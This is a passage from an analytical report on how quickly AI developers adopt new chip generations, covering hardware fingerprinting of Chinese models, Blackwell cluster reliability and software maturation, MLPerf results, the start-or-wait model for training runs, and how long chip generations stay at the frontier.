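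| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 18–19 | 500–600 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 19–20 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 22–23 | 1,100–1,650 |

The other two models are DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which came out with V4-Pro, and Kimi K3.1-Pro, which may be K3 with more training.

The matches are very strong. The best accidental match among the roughly six trillion combinations searched should be about 8 standard deviations above the noise, while the strongest evidence for each of the six models is 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. However, it identifies only the hardware that created the starting numbers. A company could in principle have created them on one Blackwell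 server and trained the model on something else, though it would have had little reason to. The analysis also does not establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

Chinese companies can use Blackwell chips without importing them. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 were going into a site in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, according to Unemployment Labs. NVIDIA's accounts don't show how common this is. Its revenue from customers based in China was $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, nearly double the figure a year earlier. At least $0.7 billion of that must have come from data-centre products, because the total exceeds NVIDIA's worldwide revenue from everything else by that amount. But a Chinese server maker can sell to anyone, and the chips may never have gone to China.

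If the fingerprints are right, DeepSeek published a model trained on Blackwell chips in the same month that OpenAI published GPT-5.5. The export controls affected the size of DeepSeek's training runs rather than their timing. Even 3,000 GB200s running for three months at 35% of their 16-bit peak would perform only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over half the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had published two years before. Training in 8-bit could at most double that. DeepSeek's runs were probably not frontier runs. OpenAI, by comparison, used more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for GPT-6 Astra.

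Other Chinese developers haven't made the change. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that some companies are turning to Chinese chips and using them for earlier stages of training than before. Access to some Blackwell chips hasn't ended the scarcity. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, blamed limited computing power for the shortcomings of its M4 model, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

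### The gap between first and typical users

Allocation hardly affects the first-use lag, because some company always receives the first chips and NVIDIA has good reason to make sure that company can use them well. Allocation has a much larger effect on how long other companies wait.

Long rental contracts prolong the gap between early and later customers. In 2023, start-ups were renting a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs under three-year agreements worth $10 million to $50 million. OpenAI also reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so its chips stay in its fleet for years. A chip that NVIDIA allocates to an early customer is therefore unavailable to others for most of its time near the frontier. Later buyers have to wait for new production, which earlier customers are also ordering.

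The gap between early and later customers closes when supply catches up with demand, as it did for Hopper during 2024, but by then the early customers are preparing for the next generation. At the pace of Blackwell's ramp, a buyer with 1% of shipments would not have collected 100,000 GPUs until the autumn of 2026, more than a year after a buyer with 10%. The first customers were installing Rubin at that point.

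## Making a new system stable and fast enough to train on

A developer with a hall full of new chips usually can't start a frontier run immediately. The chips first have to work together for hours or days without a failure, and the software has to run them at a high enough fraction of their peak speed to justify their price. Engineers can do only part of this work in advance, because some faults and bottlenecks appear only on a large cluster.

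### How cluster size multiplies failures

The chips in a training run exchange results at every step, so a failure in one of them usually stops the whole run. The developer then has to find the faulty part, bring in a spare machine and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training.

Suppose each chip, together with its share of the surrounding server and network, fails once every m days on average, and the failures are independent. A cluster of N chips then has N / m failures a day, so the mean time between them is

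m / N days.

Meta's paper on its largest 2024 model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the numbers for a real run. In 54 days of pretraining, the run stopped 466 times. Planned maintenance and operators' changes accounted for 47 of these interruptions. The other 419 were unexpected, which works out to one every 3.1 hours. The cluster had 16,384 H100s, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), so

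m = 16,384 × 54 / 419 ≈ 2,100 days.

A single H100 would therefore run almost six years between failures, but a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, cites a similar estimate for the network alone. Even if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average, a 100,000-GPU job would probably fail within half an hour.

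Meta blamed confirmed or suspected hardware problems for about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory another 72. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. The run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so each interruption wasted at most 17 minutes on average. If interruptions wasted that much time in a run on 100,000 H100s, it would lose 17 minutes for every 30 minutes of work, or more than a third of its time.

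Larger clusters therefore need faster recovery or more reliable hardware, and a later job had both. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours, only slightly more often than in Llama 3's run, which used half as many GPUs. The job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training, so the lost time averaged at most about 8 minutes per interruption.

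### Why new hardware fails more often

Failure rates per chip vary widely between clusters. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes training on "early-life" accelerators but doesn't name the chip. The table compares that cluster with the two jobs above, the training run for Meta's OPT-175B model, and the 1,024-GPU jobs at Meta that *TrainMover* (2024) mentions. The author calculated the last two columns.

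| Job or cluster | Accelerators | Interruptions | Accelerator-days per interruption | Time between interruptions on 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's early-life cluster | Over 1,600 | 5.52 a day | About 290 | 4 minutes |
| Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs | 1,024 | One every 7.9 hours | About 340 | 5 minutes |
| OPT-175B (A100) | 992 | Over 40 in two weeks | At most 350 | 5 minutes |
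| Llama 3 405B (H100) | 16,384 | 419 unexpected in 54 days | About 2,100 | 30 minutes |
| Later 32,000-GPU job | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | About 3,500 | 50 minutes |

Microsoft's new chips failed about seven times as often as Meta's H100s. The sources don't all count the same events, so only large differences like this one are informative. At Microsoft's rate, a frontier run on 100,000 chips would be impossible, because it would usually fail again before it finished restarting.

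The survey suggests that the newest GPUs have high error rates because their makers develop and ship them quickly, and because they use more power. *TrainMover*, however, cites data in which the H100 runs twice as long between failures as the older A100. Both can be true if each generation starts out unreliable and improves as its maker and users fix the faults. In that case, a chip's failure rate depends more on how long engineers have worked with it than on its generation.

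At first, many jobs on Microsoft's cluster failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before training had begun, and some faults produced no clear error code. The team began testing each machine before giving it work and automated the search for faults. The average time to restart a job fell from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes, and the time to return a faulty machine to service fell from 116 hours to 12. The team deployed its software in April 2025, and by July a job on 2,048 accelerators could run for more than 79 hours without interruption.

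Some errors didn't stop the run. Over four months, the team found mistakes in the new chip's basic mathematical software, including a routine that miscalculated the model's corrections. That bug took four days to trace. Two mistakes in the model's design took 11 and 14 days to diagnose, partly because the engineers couldn't tell at first whether the hardware, the software or the model was at fault. On a mature system, they could have ruled out the hardware and software much sooner.

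Tests on a few machines don't catch every problem. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers training on 504 B200s between August and December 2025. Five organisations worked on the project, including NVIDIA's Korean branch. Tests on two to four servers missed a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 servers were running together. Three of the 63 servers also accounted for more than half of the cases in which the operators had to leave a server out of a job. Finding and replacing a few bad machines can therefore make the whole cluster much more stable, but identifying them takes weeks of real work.

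### The GB200 in August 2025

The NVL72 rack added a new part that could fail, a backplane of copper connections that carries data between its 72 GPUs. In their August 2025 study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball reported that this backplane was still unreliable even after long tests before use. The tools for diagnosing its errors were poor, and the software was immature. They said these problems were why even the most advanced developers hadn't yet done a large training run on the system.

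A backplane fault in a GB200 rack can also take 72 GPUs out of use, compared with eight for a fault in an H100 server. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, describes the rack as "super touchy". An engineer who pushes in a tray too hastily can bend a pin, and the whole rack then has to go out of service for repair.

Patel and Nishball compared the H100 and GB200 on speed and cost. They used NVIDIA's benchmark scripts and results from NVIDIA's own H100 cluster, so the H100 figures reflect a well-run system. For the GB200, they tested two mixture-of-experts models, Llama 4 400B and DeepSeek's 670-billion-parameter model. Including networking and storage, a typical large buyer paid about $250,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server, or about $31,000 per GPU, and $3.9 million for a GB200 rack, or about $54,000 per GPU. After adding power and other running costs, they estimated that the GB200's total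 cost per GPU was 1.6 times the H100's.

The GB200 therefore had to train more than 1.6 times as fast to be worth its price. On paper this is easy, since its 16-bit peak is 2.5 times the H100's. But the comparison depends on how much of that peak each system reaches. By the end of 2024, H100s were training GPT-3 at 54% utilization. To match them on cost, a GB200 would need

1.6 × 990 × 54% / 2,500 ≈ 34%.

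If the GB200 loses a tenth more of its time to failures than the H100 does, the figure rises to 38%. A new system can easily miss either target. The H100 had reached only 34% on the same test in January 2024, about a year after its mass deployment began.

### How software speeds up chips after launch

The H100's rise from 34% to 54% took less than a year and needed no new hardware. Patel and Nishball report results for training GPT-3 on 128 H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's software. By December 2024, those GPUs were doing as much training as 203 would have with the January software.

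NVIDIA's engineers achieved this mainly by rewriting kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. Some new kernels combined several operations, so the GPU spent less time moving data in and out of memory. Others used fewer of the GPU's processor cores to exchange data between GPUs, leaving more cores for training. In 8-bit training, utilization rose from 29.5% to 39.5%, and the cost fell from 72 to 54 cents per million tokens.

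These gains eventually slow. For Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, H100 performance improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025. But a developer that waits for the gains to slow may wait two years. Inflection AI published its H100-trained model in November 2023, before any of the 2024 improvements.

Blackwell's software was still improving quickly in 2026. In June, NVIDIA reported that training DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 had sped up from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU in three months. If the GB300's 8-bit peak is about 5,000 teraFLOP/s, like the GB200's, utilization rose from 26% to 33%. One of the main changes let the GPUs run a whole training step without waiting for instructions from the CPU. These waits take up a larger share of the time on faster chips, because the GPU finishes its work sooner. These are NVIDIA's own measurements, but the improvement is consistent with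 the H100's history.

### What MLPerf shows about Blackwell

The MLPerf benchmark provides more evidence, although it isn't fully independent. Companies choose and tune the systems they enter, and other participants review the results. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, also publishes the companies' descriptions of their results. *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) says these descriptions don't reflect MLCommons' views.

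In the June 2026 round, the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to the required quality in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. Microsoft's Azure trained Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200s. These times are so short because the required quality is far below that of a finished model. By November, Azure had entered a cluster of 10,240 GB200s, the same size as NVIDIA's largest entry (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*).

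These entries show that the software can coordinate thousands of Blackwell GPUs, but the runs are too short to test reliability. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of 8,192 GPUs would be interrupted about every six hours. A two-minute run would therefore have only a 0.5% chance of an interruption, and a cluster that failed ten times as often would still usually finish the test.

Larger clusters also don't speed up the benchmark in proportion to their size. In November, 1,024 GB300s took 8.03 minutes on DeepSeek-V3. CoreWeave's cluster in June had eight times as many GPUs but was only about four times as fast. The software changed between the two rounds, and the benchmark's fixed task puts large clusters at a disadvantage. A frontier developer can give a larger cluster a larger model and more data per step, which wastes less of its capacity.

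NVIDIA also reports training speed-ups for some customers. Cohere trained three times as fast on GB200 racks, and Thinking Machines Lab trained twice as fast on the GB300 as on the previous generation. Both speed-ups exceed Patel and Nishball's 1.6-fold threshold. Higgsfield, a video company, cut its training time by 30% on Blackwell systems, a 1.4-fold speed-up that is below the threshold. These examples show that Blackwell can pass the threshold but not how often it does, because NVIDIA chose them and doesn't fully describe the older systems.

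### Why a generation's gains come in stages

Much of a new generation's advertised speed comes from shorter number formats. A developer that moves from 16-bit training on the H100 to the GB200 gets at most 2.5 times the speed in 16-bit, 5 times in 8-bit and 10 times in 4-bit. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, found that the B200 has only 14% more 16-bit speed than the H100 per unit area of silicon. Most of Blackwell's advantage came from using about twice as much silicon and from the shorter formats.

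The circuits for these formats work from the first day, but learning how to train with them takes longer. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so to cover both large and small quantities, the software has to divide a model's numbers into small blocks and give each block its own scale. Rounding errors can still build up over a long run. Training of Microsoft's early-life model collapsed only after 25,000 steps, because of a design flaw that didn't do the same damage in smaller models. Rounding problems could stay hidden in the same way, so short, cheap tests aren't enough to show that a new format is safe for a run that costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

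According to SemiAnalysis, AI companies training trillion-parameter models in 8-bit on H100s were reaching up to 35% utilization by 2024, about two years after the chip's release. But Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 16-bit that year. Even 8-bit runs used higher-precision formats for some of the work. Developers of mixture-of-experts models usually left attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, in 16-bit. NVIDIA introduced an 8-bit method for attention in the June 2026 MLPerf round, almost four years after the H100's release.

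Developers are at an earlier stage with 4-bit training. In the MLPerf round of late 2025, NVIDIA trained models in 4-bit but switched to 8-bit for the last few steps. By June 2026, it had also used 4-bit to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. That was 18 months after Blackwell's first production shipments (early December 2024 to June 2026, author's calculation). Other developers will probably take longer, because NVIDIA has the most expertise in the format and a commercial reason to prove that it works.

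Models also have to change to suit the rack. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its specialised parts, called experts, which may be on different GPUs. If a developer spreads the experts over more than one H100 server, much of this traffic must use the slower network between servers. Patel and Nishball list only four practical ways to divide a layer's work and its experts among the eight GPUs of one server, but the NVL72 allows many more.

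A developer that moves an existing model design to the new racks benefits from the faster chips but may not gain much from the larger group of connected chips. To use the larger group fully, researchers have to design a model with, for example, more or larger experts, and test smaller versions before the main run. They can plan this before the racks arrive, but they can't measure the speed until then. The first frontier model trained on a new generation of chips may therefore use a design and number format from the previous generation.

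### The forecast for the end of 2025

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball were confident that GB200 software would improve considerably before the end of the year. They also expected significant efficiency gains as developers designed models for the larger racks. They thought the GB200 was progressing only slightly more slowly than earlier generations had, but expected its reliability problems to continue.

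The forecast held up well. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, trained partly on GB200s, in December 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, trained entirely on them, in early February 2026. To release the second model by then, OpenAI must have been running substantial jobs on the racks by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2 came out 14 months after Microsoft got its first GB200 rack running, which Lockwood dates to October 2024.

But the software was far from finished at the end of 2025. The GB300 got 27% faster on DeepSeek-V3 in three months of 2026, which shows how much speed was still missing when the first models came out. Developers evidently started training once the system was good enough, rather than waiting for mature software.

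Patel and Nishball may also have blamed software and reliability too much. In August 2025, few developers had enough GB200s for a frontier run. Even the first building at Abilene, with half the GPUs that GPT-6 Astra would need, was not full until late September, so OpenAI could not have completed a run of that size there that summer even with perfect software.

The second building was full by late December. If Astra was the model that Sam Altman mentioned on 12 March 2026, its run began no more than about 11 weeks after the building was full. OpenAI could move that fast partly because it had been running jobs in the first building since September and could find many of the faults there while Crusoe and Oracle finished the second.

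## Starting on old chips or waiting for new ones

A developer with a working H100 cluster and a Blackwell cluster on order has to decide whether to start training its next model now or wait for the new chips. Waiting gives the run faster chips but less time before the planned release. The better choice depends mainly on how soon the developer needs the model and how soon the new cluster will work.

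### The start-or-wait model

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, reduced this decision to a short calculation for Epoch AI. A developer has a fixed budget and has to finish training by a deadline, T. It buys its chips on the day training starts, S, and keeps them until the end. The speed that a dollar buys grows smoothly at a rate g:

H(t) = H₀ × e^(gt)

The run lasts T − S years, so each dollar buys a total amount of computation equal to

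(T − S) × H(S).

A later start raises H(S) but shortens the run length, T − S. The total is largest where its derivative with respect to S is zero, which happens when g × (T − S) = 1, so the best run length is 1/g.

Earlier work at Epoch AI found that the speed a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years, so the growth rate g is about 0.281 per year and the best run lasts 3.55 years, or 42.6 months. Waiting a month gets the developer chips with about 2.4% more speed per dollar. With six months left, that month uses up 17% of the available time, so the developer should start immediately. Waiting is worthwhile only when more than 42.6 months remain.

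Waiting also brings larger budgets and better algorithms. Budgets for the largest runs were growing much faster than chip performance, and better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less computation. Both make a later start more attractive, so their growth rates add to g and shorten the best run.

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined growth rate per year | Best run length (months) |
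|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.281 | 42.6 |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.822 | 14.6 |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | 1.85 | 6.5 |
| Chips and budgets, with new chips added during the run | — | 42.6 |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms, with new chips added during the run | — | 10.2 |

The last two rows cover a developer that can spend new money on extra chips after training has started. It no longer has to wait for its budget to grow, so the limit with chips and budgets returns to 42.6 months. The developer can't add better algorithms in the same way, because it largely fixes its training method at the start. Sevilla and colleagues added the 10.2-month case only in May 2026.

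The estimate for algorithms is the least certain input. It came from a 44-fold efficiency gain over seven years in image recognition, and the paper warned that progress had probably been faster for some types of algorithm. A later update by Epoch AI assumed that each year algorithms improve threefold and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, which gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The update left budgets out because developers can now add chips in the middle of a run.

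These figures are limits on how long a run should last. They don't predict the adoption lag, because the model assumes that the developer always buys the newest chip on the first day of training, and can buy as many as its budget allows. Long runs do make chips older by the time an AI model comes out, since a nine-month run adds nine months to the hardware's age.

### When faster chips arrive all at once

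New chips actually arrive in generations. Suppose D months remain before the deadline, and a new cluster that trains k times as fast will be ready in w months. If the developer starts now on the old cluster, it gets D months of training at the old speed. If it waits, it gets the equivalent of k × (D − w) months. Waiting therefore pays only when

w < D × (1 − 1/k).

A GB200 has about 2.5 times the 16-bit peak speed of an H100. With six months left and the same number of chips, the developer should wait at most 3.6 months. But the GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run. On a fixed budget, the developer can afford fewer of them, so k falls to about 1.56 and the longest worthwhile wait falls to 2.2 months.

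A separate estimate gives a similar result. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than a cluster of B300s that is equally fast at 8-bit precision. On a fixed budget, that makes k 1.5 and the limit two months.

The table shows how other shortcomings of a new cluster reduce the time worth waiting for it. The author calculated these time limits from the formula. The last row compares the 54% utilization that mature H100 software reached on GPT-3 with an assumed 40% for the new system.

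| New cluster compared with the old one | k | Longest worthwhile wait, D = 3 months | D = 6 months | D = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of chips | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Same budget | 1.56 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Half as many chips | 1.25 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Same budget and lower utilization | 1.16 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The wait, w, ends only when the new cluster can train reliably, which may be long after the chip's launch. OpenAI's Abilene site had 100,000 Blackwell GPUs in December 2025, 12 to 13 months after the first production shipments in early December 2024. A 12-month wait is worthwhile only if the deadline is more than 20 months away with the same number of chips, or 33 months away on the same budget. A developer that already had a large H100 cluster in December 2024 therefore had good reason to keep starting runs on it.

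The formula also shows that waiting rarely makes sense. If a new generation arrives every 24 months and runs have six months to finish, waiting makes sense only in the last 3.6 months before the new cluster is ready, which is 15% of the time. On a fixed budget, the share is 9%. Both shares would double if generations arrived every year with the same gain in speed.

Sevilla and colleagues expected chip generations to change the best length for a training run by only a few months. That is small compared with a limit of three and a half years, but it can be longer than an entire training run.

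A developer that already has the old cluster can also start there, save a checkpoint and continue on the new chips when they are ready. With D = 6, w = 3 and k = 2.5, this gives the equivalent of 10.5 months on the old cluster, compared with 7.5 for waiting and 6 for staying on the old chips. The calculation leaves out the work of moving, which can be substantial because the software has to run on both systems and give consistent results. But a company with a large fleet has no reason to leave its old chips idle while it waits, so it mostly has to decide which model to train on which cluster.

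### Do developers plan this way?

In 2023, *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the model on data from real runs. Of the 746 runs it took from Epoch AI's datasets, only 95 had a training time and the other necessary information. The longest of these took 4,320 hours, or about six months. That was within all but the shortest limit, which was 5.4 months and used a newer estimate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI now gives 6.5 months for the same case, which is longer than any of the 95 runs.

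The data on chips fit the model much less well. The average run used a GPU that was 2.54 years old. The average was about the same for runs longer than 100 hours (2.53 years) and higher for runs above 10²⁰ FLOP (about 3 years). According to the analysis, the average run got about half the speed per dollar of the best available hardware.

At Epoch AI's rate, 2.54 years of progress would produce roughly this twofold penalty. But the analysis gave each type of GPU a single price, whatever its age. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. If its value keeps falling at that rate, it is worth about 43% of its original price after 2.54 years. The old chip is then about as fast as a new one per dollar of current value. The penalty applies to a developer that pays the original price for an old design, but mostly disappears for one that already owns the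 chips. Neither calculation includes the electricity that newer chips save.

The analysis also found no sign that developers were giving up training time to get better chips. If they were, longer runs should have used less cost-effective hardware than shorter runs in the same year. That pattern appeared only in 2016, which had just four runs. Longer runs also got far more computation per dollar, but this result is less informative because the analysis counted the full price of the chips as a cost of each run, which would almost always make a longer run look better.

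That accounting method comes from the model and is one of its main weaknesses. After a three-month run, a developer can use its chips for another model or rent them out. If the chips were worthless afterwards, a three-month run would get only about 18% of the computation per dollar of a 42.6-month run (author's calculation, with g = 0.281), and no developer would choose it to save money. If a developer could instead rent any number of chips for any length of time, its best choice under the model would be to wait until the last moment and then rent an enormous cluster. But no cloud company has that many spare chips, and each chip contributes less when a developer spreads training over too many.

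The analysis's other main objection is that progress comes in steps. New chips appeared every one to two years, and most runs were too short for a delay to make a better chip available. Members of the EleutherAI community also said that developers found progress in chips and algorithms too unpredictable to plan around. The analysis reports more than 95% confidence that the model did not describe past decisions.

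Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's chief executive and the model's lead author, later agreed in a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* that other considerations affect how long developers train. He thought they mostly weigh how much the AI model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. But he still thought the argument gave a good upper limit, and he expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

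The two positions are compatible. A limit on run length can hold even if no developer calculates it, because a run that exceeds it will tend to be outperformed by one that started later with better chips and methods. Sevilla and colleagues argued in 2022 that, for this reason, the largest model in any quarter should come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length. But the limit alone is little help in predicting which chips a developer will choose for a three-month run.

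Training runs have been getting closer to the limit. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 large language models published since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. At that rate, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. If runs get that long, a new generation of chips will arrive during more of them, and the choice between starting and waiting will matter more often.

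The 2023 sample may also be a poor guide to today's frontier. Its threshold for a large run was 10²⁰ FLOP, while GPT-3 took about 3,000 times as much compute and Inflection-2 about 100,000 times as much. The study took place in spring 2023, before the first known notable model trained on the H100, and most of the GPUs in its sample were V100s and A100s. University groups and small companies often use whatever chips they have, whereas a frontier developer may order a new cluster for its next model.

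The sample's three-year average is plausible for some frontier runs but shouldn't be used as an estimate for all of them. GPT-4, trained on A100s, came out 34 months after that chip's launch, while Llama 3.1 405B, trained on H100s, came out only 22 months after that chip's release.

### When the last frontier run ends

Once a generation of chips reaches the frontier, developers can keep training frontier models on it for years. Epoch AI measured how long by finding the last frontier model trained on each chip. It combined its datasets of notable models and AI hardware, leaving out consumer graphics cards. The resulting data covered 149 frontier models and 14 chip designs.

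If developers are still using a chip, the date of the last frontier model trained on it isn't known yet. Epoch AI therefore excluded any design that had trained a frontier model published in the previous seven months. Among the V100 and newer designs, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same chip were seven months or less, so a design with no new frontier model for seven months had probably left the frontier. The same method gave a six-month cut-off for all notable models.

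| Models and chip designs | Designs | Median lifespan (years) | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 | 2.3–4.5 |
| Frontier models, older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 | 0.6–3.7 |
| Frontier models, all designs | 12 | 2.7 | 0.6–4.5 |
| Notable models, V100 and newer | 9 | 2.1 | 0.3–6.5 |

The figure for notable models looks odd, since a chip should stay useful for ordinary training after it leaves the frontier. This happened because the nine designs include several unpopular ones that trained few notable models and soon disappeared from the data. As expected, the longest lifespan is greater for notable models, at 6.5 years. Older chips also trained few frontier models, averaging 2.1 each compared with 9.3 for the V100 and newer designs, so a single model could change an older chip's measured lifespan a lot.

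Epoch AI couldn't identify the chips used to train 24 frontier models. It concluded that 15 of these models could not have changed the result, because none of the chips they might plausibly have used would have gained a later final date. The other nine could have extended a chip's lifespan. But publication delays make lifespans look longer than the actual period of use.

The exclusion rule may make the periods of frontier use look too short, because a design enters the data only after the last frontier model trained on it comes out. Designs that developers drop early are therefore counted sooner than those they keep using. With only five designs from the V100 onwards, adding one or two long-lived ones could raise the median.

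The 3.9-year median lifespan doesn't measure how soon developers first use a chip at the frontier. It would be the same whether they started after one month or 40.

IFP used the roughly four-year figure to predict that Hopper chips would remain relevant for frontier training throughout 2026. Adding 3.9 years to the H100's release on 21 September 2022 gives August 2026, and the upper end of Epoch AI's range gives March 2027. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 partly on Hopper systems. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so if it was a frontier model, Hopper had already lasted about 3.2 years from the H100's release.

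IFP expected future chip generations to leave the frontier sooner, because NVIDIA had gone from releasing a new generation every two to three years to releasing roughly one a year. This is plausible, since more frequent releases give developers more reasons to switch, but each release may offer a smaller improvement.

### The installed stock by generation

Developers can't train many frontier models on a new generation of chips until data centres have enough of those chips, and replacing the ones already there takes years. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's working NVIDIA computing power came from each generation. It took the mix of chips in known clusters, which cover about a fifth of NVIDIA's data-centre sales, and scaled it up to match the company's revenue. It assumed that chips go into use three months after sale and last five years on average.

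The table gives each generation's share of the total 16-bit speed. A dash means that the generation had no measurable share.

| Quarter | Volta | Ampere | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | 74% | 24% | — |
| Second quarter of 2021 | 50% | 49% | — |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | 33% | 66% | — |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 12% | 87% | — |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% |
| First quarter of 2024 | 4% | 47% | 49% |
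| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% |

By the end of 2024, total computing power was about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or roughly the equivalent of four million H100s. An older generation typically fell below half of the total about four years after its introduction, close to the median frontier lifespan. The dates are approximate. The data show Volta chips in use in early 2017, before NVIDIA announced the V100, so some chips appear at least a quarter too early.

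Ampere chips passed half of the total in the third quarter of 2021, 14 to 17 months after the A100's launch on 14 May 2020. Hopper passed half in the second quarter of 2024, 18 to 21 months after the H100's release on 21 September 2022.

Blackwell was faster, passing half of the combined computing power of Hopper and Blackwell within 11 months of its first production shipments (early December 2024 to October 2025, author's calculation). NVIDIA said it had shipped four million Hopper GPUs outside China through October 2025, and Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million. The 2.54 to 3 million Blackwell GPUs shipped by then, each equivalent to 2.53 H100s, had 60% to 65% of the two generations' combined computing power. Blackwell would still have had more than half if all the Ampere chips in use at the end of 2024 were included. IFP similarly expected Hopper to have slightly over a third of the two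 generations' total by the end of 2025.

Hopper made up about a third of the total when Inflection AI published Inflection-2, the first known frontier model trained on Hopper, in November 2023. Ampere made up about two-thirds when Microsoft and NVIDIA published Megatron-Turing NLG, the first known frontier model trained on Ampere, in October 2021. Blackwell had passed half before any known frontier model trained on it came out.

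A worldwide shortage of Blackwell chips probably doesn't explain all of the lag before their first use in a frontier training run. Millions of the chips existed by the autumn of 2025, but few sites had enough for a frontier run, and the racks were still difficult to operate. Part of the lag is also a matter of definition, because the Blackwell figures count shipments, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that delivered chips may take additional time to come online.

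Sales change faster than the installed stock. By January 2026, the H100 had fallen below 10% of NVIDIA's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The B300 brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue. Millions of Hopper chips were still in data centres, and their owners had to decide what to do with them.

### Why old chips leave the frontier

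Most chips still work when their generation leaves the frontier. If chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, as Epoch AI assumes, about 77% still work at the median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years (author's calculation). The five-year average is uncertain because the studies Epoch AI used imply about three to nine years between failures, and engineers can repair some failures.

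The supply of old chips limits their use in frontier training runs more than wear does. OpenAI's cluster for GPT-6 Astra had a 16-bit peak of about 250 exaFLOP/s if its GPUs were GB200s. Matching it would take about 250,000 H100s or 800,000 A100s. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, according to IFP. Those Hopper chips alone had about 80% of the Astra cluster's peak speed, so a company could still do a very large run on Hopper. But Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to only about 900,000 standard A100s shipped worldwide since the start of 2022. Even counting earlier shipments, no developer could have assembled 800,000 of them in one place.

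A shortage of power can also lead owners to replace old chips. A GB200 does about 1.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as an H100 and 2.7 times as much as an A100 (author's calculation from peak speeds and power ratings). If a site has no spare power, its owner gains much more by replacing A100s than by replacing H100s. But GB200 racks need liquid cooling, so an owner may prefer to keep H100s in an air-cooled hall and build a new hall for GB200s.

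Developers also keep old chips available because they own them or rent them on long contracts. A developer that bought its chips can't recover most of what it paid by leaving them idle, and one that rents usually has to keep paying whether or not it uses them. A three-year H100 contract that started in August 2023, during the H100 shortage, would have run until August 2026. Until then, using those chips for another training run would have added little to the developer's spending, though it would have kept them from doing other work.

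The value of that other work depends heavily on inference, or running finished models for users. CoreWeave co-founder Brannin McBee said in April 2026 that the company's prices for Ampere chips had risen during 2025, while its Hopper prices had stayed within about 10% of where they started the year. He attributed this largely to inference, according to PC Gamer. CoreWeave benefits when people believe old chips keep their value, but its prices are consistent with other signs of scarcity. For example, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

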